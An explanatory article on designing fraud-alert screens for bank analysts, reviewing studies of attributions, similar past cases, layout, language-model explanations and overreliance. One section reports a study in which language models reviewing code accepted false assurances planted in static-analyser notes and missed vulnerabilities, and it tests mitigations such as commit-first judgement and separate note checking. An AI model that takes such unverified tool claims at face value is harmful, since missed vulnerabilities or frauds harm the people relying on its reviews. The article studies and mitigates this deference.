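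The two experiments differ in several ways, including the number of facts and how often the model was wrong. Le and colleagues also had no group that worked without help, so their result shows that comparing evidence can be better than seeing a prediction from a poor model, but not that the evidence improves on a person's own judgement. Jain and colleagues similarly showed raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. The arguments didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, perhaps because the raters ignored them.

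If a fraud alert has only two possible explanations, "fraud" and "honest", a second list of evidence would add nothing, because each fact's weight for one is its weight for the other with the sign reversed. The approach becomes useful only if the bank splits these into more specific explanations. A thief may have taken over the account, a swindler may have talked the customer into paying, or the customer may be travelling with a new phone. An unfamiliar phone is evidence for the thief and the traveller, but only weak evidence for the swindler, whose victim would normally use their own phone. The distinction also affects what to check, because a customer under a swindler's influence will confirm by telephone that they authorised the payment.

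### Similar past alerts

An analyst could also compare the alert with earlier ones whose outcomes the bank knows. Unlike an attribution, those outcomes give the analyst new information about how often such alerts are right. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) built a display of this kind in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. It plots the most similar past cases around the current one, with the closest matches nearest, and colours each by its true outcome.

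Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. Two payments may match on everything except the amount, yet a model with a rule about amounts may treat them very differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore compared cases by their SHAP values as well as their facts, so that matching alerts could be ones the model had raised for similar reasons.

The test of the display used simulated users, who estimated the chance of fraud from the outcomes of the past cases, weighting each case by 1 divided by its distance. If a fraud lies at distance 1 and two honest payments lie at distances 2 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the estimate is 1/1.75, or 57%. A user who ignored distance would estimate 33%.

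On three of four datasets, including one from a Dutch bank, these estimates mostly ranked the alerts better than the model's own confidence did. Matching by SHAP values gave the best results on three datasets, and ignoring distance gave the worst on all four. On the bank's data, the simulated user needed about 20 past cases to do better than the model.

Analysts may find 20 matched cases hard to interpret. If the base rate of fraud is 15% and the matching adds no information, a set of 20 will contain between one and six frauds about 94% of the time. An analyst who sees six might take that for a strong warning. The outcomes can also be wrong or missing, so Weerts and colleagues recommend marking unverified cases in a separate colour.

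Four fraud analysts at the bank rated the display 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness and just under 6 for ease of use. They said it matched their intuitions about which detection rules to trust. The researchers did not test whether the display improved the analysts' decisions, and professionals have also liked factor lists that did not help them.

### The layout of the list

The evidence on layout is more limited. Some comes from experiments and some from people's difficulties with a particular tool, but much of the usual advice rests on reasoning alone. The table separates what people did or reported from advice that goes beyond that evidence.

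| Choice | Findings with people | Advice that goes beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factors | Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected choices | Show about four, with the rest combined in one line |
| Names and units | Sandia's analysts struggled with raw feature names, and people in Kornowicz's pretest did not understand bar charts well | Write "£1,840, usually under £300" |
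| Comparison group | Security analysts asked for more context in interviews | Print the expected value beside the actual one |
| Signs and colours | The fraud studies used red and green but did not compare them with other designs | Add the words "raises" and "lowers" for people who cannot tell red from green |
| Total score | The score lowered fraud analysts' sensitivity in one study and raised it in the next | Show it after the analyst's first judgement |

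A short list can hide facts in the customer's favour. If the screen shows only the four largest attributions in the opening example, it leaves out the nine-year-old account, the only factor that lowered the score. The visible amounts then add up to 0.97 instead of 0.91, and every line points towards fraud. A designer could avoid this by always including the strongest factor for and against fraud.

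The comparison group can change the meaning of a line in the explanation as much as the baseline can. A payment of £1,840 is large for this customer but might be ordinary among people paying a holiday deposit. The customer's own history is the better comparison for spotting a thief, while similar payments are better for recognising an innocent reason. The screen should show which comparison group it uses.

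In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing the AI's verdict alone did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, but adding a confidence level to the verdict did (p = 0.042), even though the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well and the instructions warned that the verdict could be wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

A bank can also have a language model turn the factor list into a paragraph. The main worry is that fluent text makes wrong alerts more convincing. *Show me the evidence* tested this with 208 online workers, who saw claims that a language model had judged true or false, half of them wrongly. Participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research, which resembles a choice between upholding an alert and escalating it.

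All participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
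| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, and d' was about 1.0 in all three groups. But the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the use of wrong verdicts would run from about 4 points lower with the verdict explanation than with no explanation to about 12 points higher.

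The clearer change was that people who read an explanation were much less likely to open both documents. They may have needed less evidence because the explanation summarised it, and some said that comparing the two helped them spot the AI's errors. On a fraud desk, checking less could lead to omission errors, such as missing the change of address in the earlier example.

These results seem to conflict with the harm that Jain and colleagues found from an AI's verdict and reasoning, but the comparisons differ. Jain and colleagues compared showing both with giving no help, whereas in the fact-checking study even the group without an explanation saw a verdict. Much of the harm may therefore come from showing a verdict with any kind of support, and the wording may add little. An alert also gives analysts a verdict before they read any explanation.

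A review of about 50 papers (Microsoft, 2024) recommends explanations that help people verify an answer, first-person expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") and having the AI critique its own output. It reports that each can reduce overreliance. The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking study had a similar purpose, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

### Language models as reviewers

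If a bank uses a language model to review alerts, the model may also defer to the tool that raised them. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested for this kind of deference in software security. They asked language models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability and gave them notes from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

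False assurances made the model less accurate, while false alarms made it more accurate. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable pieces of code with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of the repaired pieces with true notes and 79% with false alarms. After a false alarm, the model looked for the check and found it, but after an assurance it had a reason to stop looking. It disputed 80% of the false alarms and only 28% of the false assurances.

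Liu and Gao then predicted that another seven models would follow false assurances more than false alarms. On average they did, by 16 percentage points, although one of the seven showed no such pattern.

The weakness was mainly that the notes went unchecked. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A model that reviewed fraud alerts this way might dismiss many real frauds along with the false alerts.

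They also tested a machine version of cognitive forcing, in which the model judged the code before seeing the notes and then reconsidered. On a development set, this commit-first method raised accuracy with true notes by 5 points (p = 0.023). The gain against false assurances was also only about 5 points. People in the meal experiment, by contrast, became noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. A bank should therefore not use language models to predict how a display will affect its analysts.

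A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared every note with the code, and a second call made the judgement after seeing which notes the code contradicted. On new examples, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). Another model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls.

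In one of Liu and Gao's failed attempts, rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of examples. On a fresh set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, and the difference was not significant. A bank that tests eight layouts on the same few hundred alerts and keeps the best one could easily choose a layout whose advantage does not carry over to new alerts.

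### One alert, redesigned

These results suggest a different screen for the £1,840 payment. The analyst first sees the payment and the account history, without the score or the factors, and marks the payment as probably fraudulent, probably legitimate or unclear. The software then shows this table, which uses invented customer habits.

| Fact | Usual for this customer | Fits | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
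| Payee is new | One new payee a month | Theft, swindle or deposit | What the customer says the payment is for |
| Phone is new to the bank | Same phone for three years | Theft or replacement phone | How and where the customer registered it |
| Amount is £1,840 | Under £300 | Theft, swindle or deposit | Booking or invoice |
| Time is 2:14 | 8:00 to 22:00 | Theft or travel | Recent card payments abroad |
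| Account is nine years old | – | Honest customer | Recent changes of address or password |

Below the table, the screen shows that 4 of the 20 most similar resolved alerts were fraud, next to the average fraud rate of 15% for the whole queue. Analysts can click a button to see the score of 0.91 and the attributions.

The evidence for the first judgement comes from the meal experiment and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's finding about people's own estimates, both with lay participants. Making a first judgement takes time, so the bank could require it only for large payments. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision most.

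The column of records replaces the attributions because evidence helped Jain's less practised raters without misleading them. Those raters had the quotations on screen, and in the fact-checking study, where documents were a click away, almost everyone opened at least one. The bank should therefore display each record beside its fact, since an analyst who has to search three other systems for it may not bother.

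The "fits" column follows Miller's proposal. Le and colleagues found a benefit, but Kornowicz did not. No experiment cited here supports the column of usual values, which is included because a baseline can reverse a factor's meaning. Only the simulations and the four analysts' ratings support the similar alerts, so these are the easiest part to drop if the screen becomes crowded.

The last row shows a fact in the customer's favour and a way to test it. Liu and Gao's models tended to accept reassurances without checking, and an analyst might do the same on seeing that an account is nine years old. Card payments at a foreign airport and a hotel booking would support releasing the money, because they suggest that the customer is travelling. If someone changed the postal address two days ago, the account's age is not very reassuring.

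The screen now shows the attributions only when the analyst clicks a button, because real factor lists slowed the fraud analysts without detectably improving their decisions. It has no written summary because people in the fact-checking study opened less of the evidence when they were given one.

The bank could also tell analysts how their cases turned out, since immediate feedback seemed to help in one of Bansal's tasks. Real outcomes arrive late, so the bank might mix in old alerts with known answers, including false alarms, to give quick feedback and measure analysts' false-alarm rate. Reviewing these old alerts would leave analysts less time for live cases. This part of the design is an untested proposal.

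The parts could work against each other. When Liu and Gao combined commit-first with separate checking, the gains did not add together. The bank should therefore switch each part on for a random share of alerts instead of introducing them all at once. It should also repeat the comparison after several months, when analysts know the screen well, because Jain's raters stopped benefiting from the evidence once they had practised.
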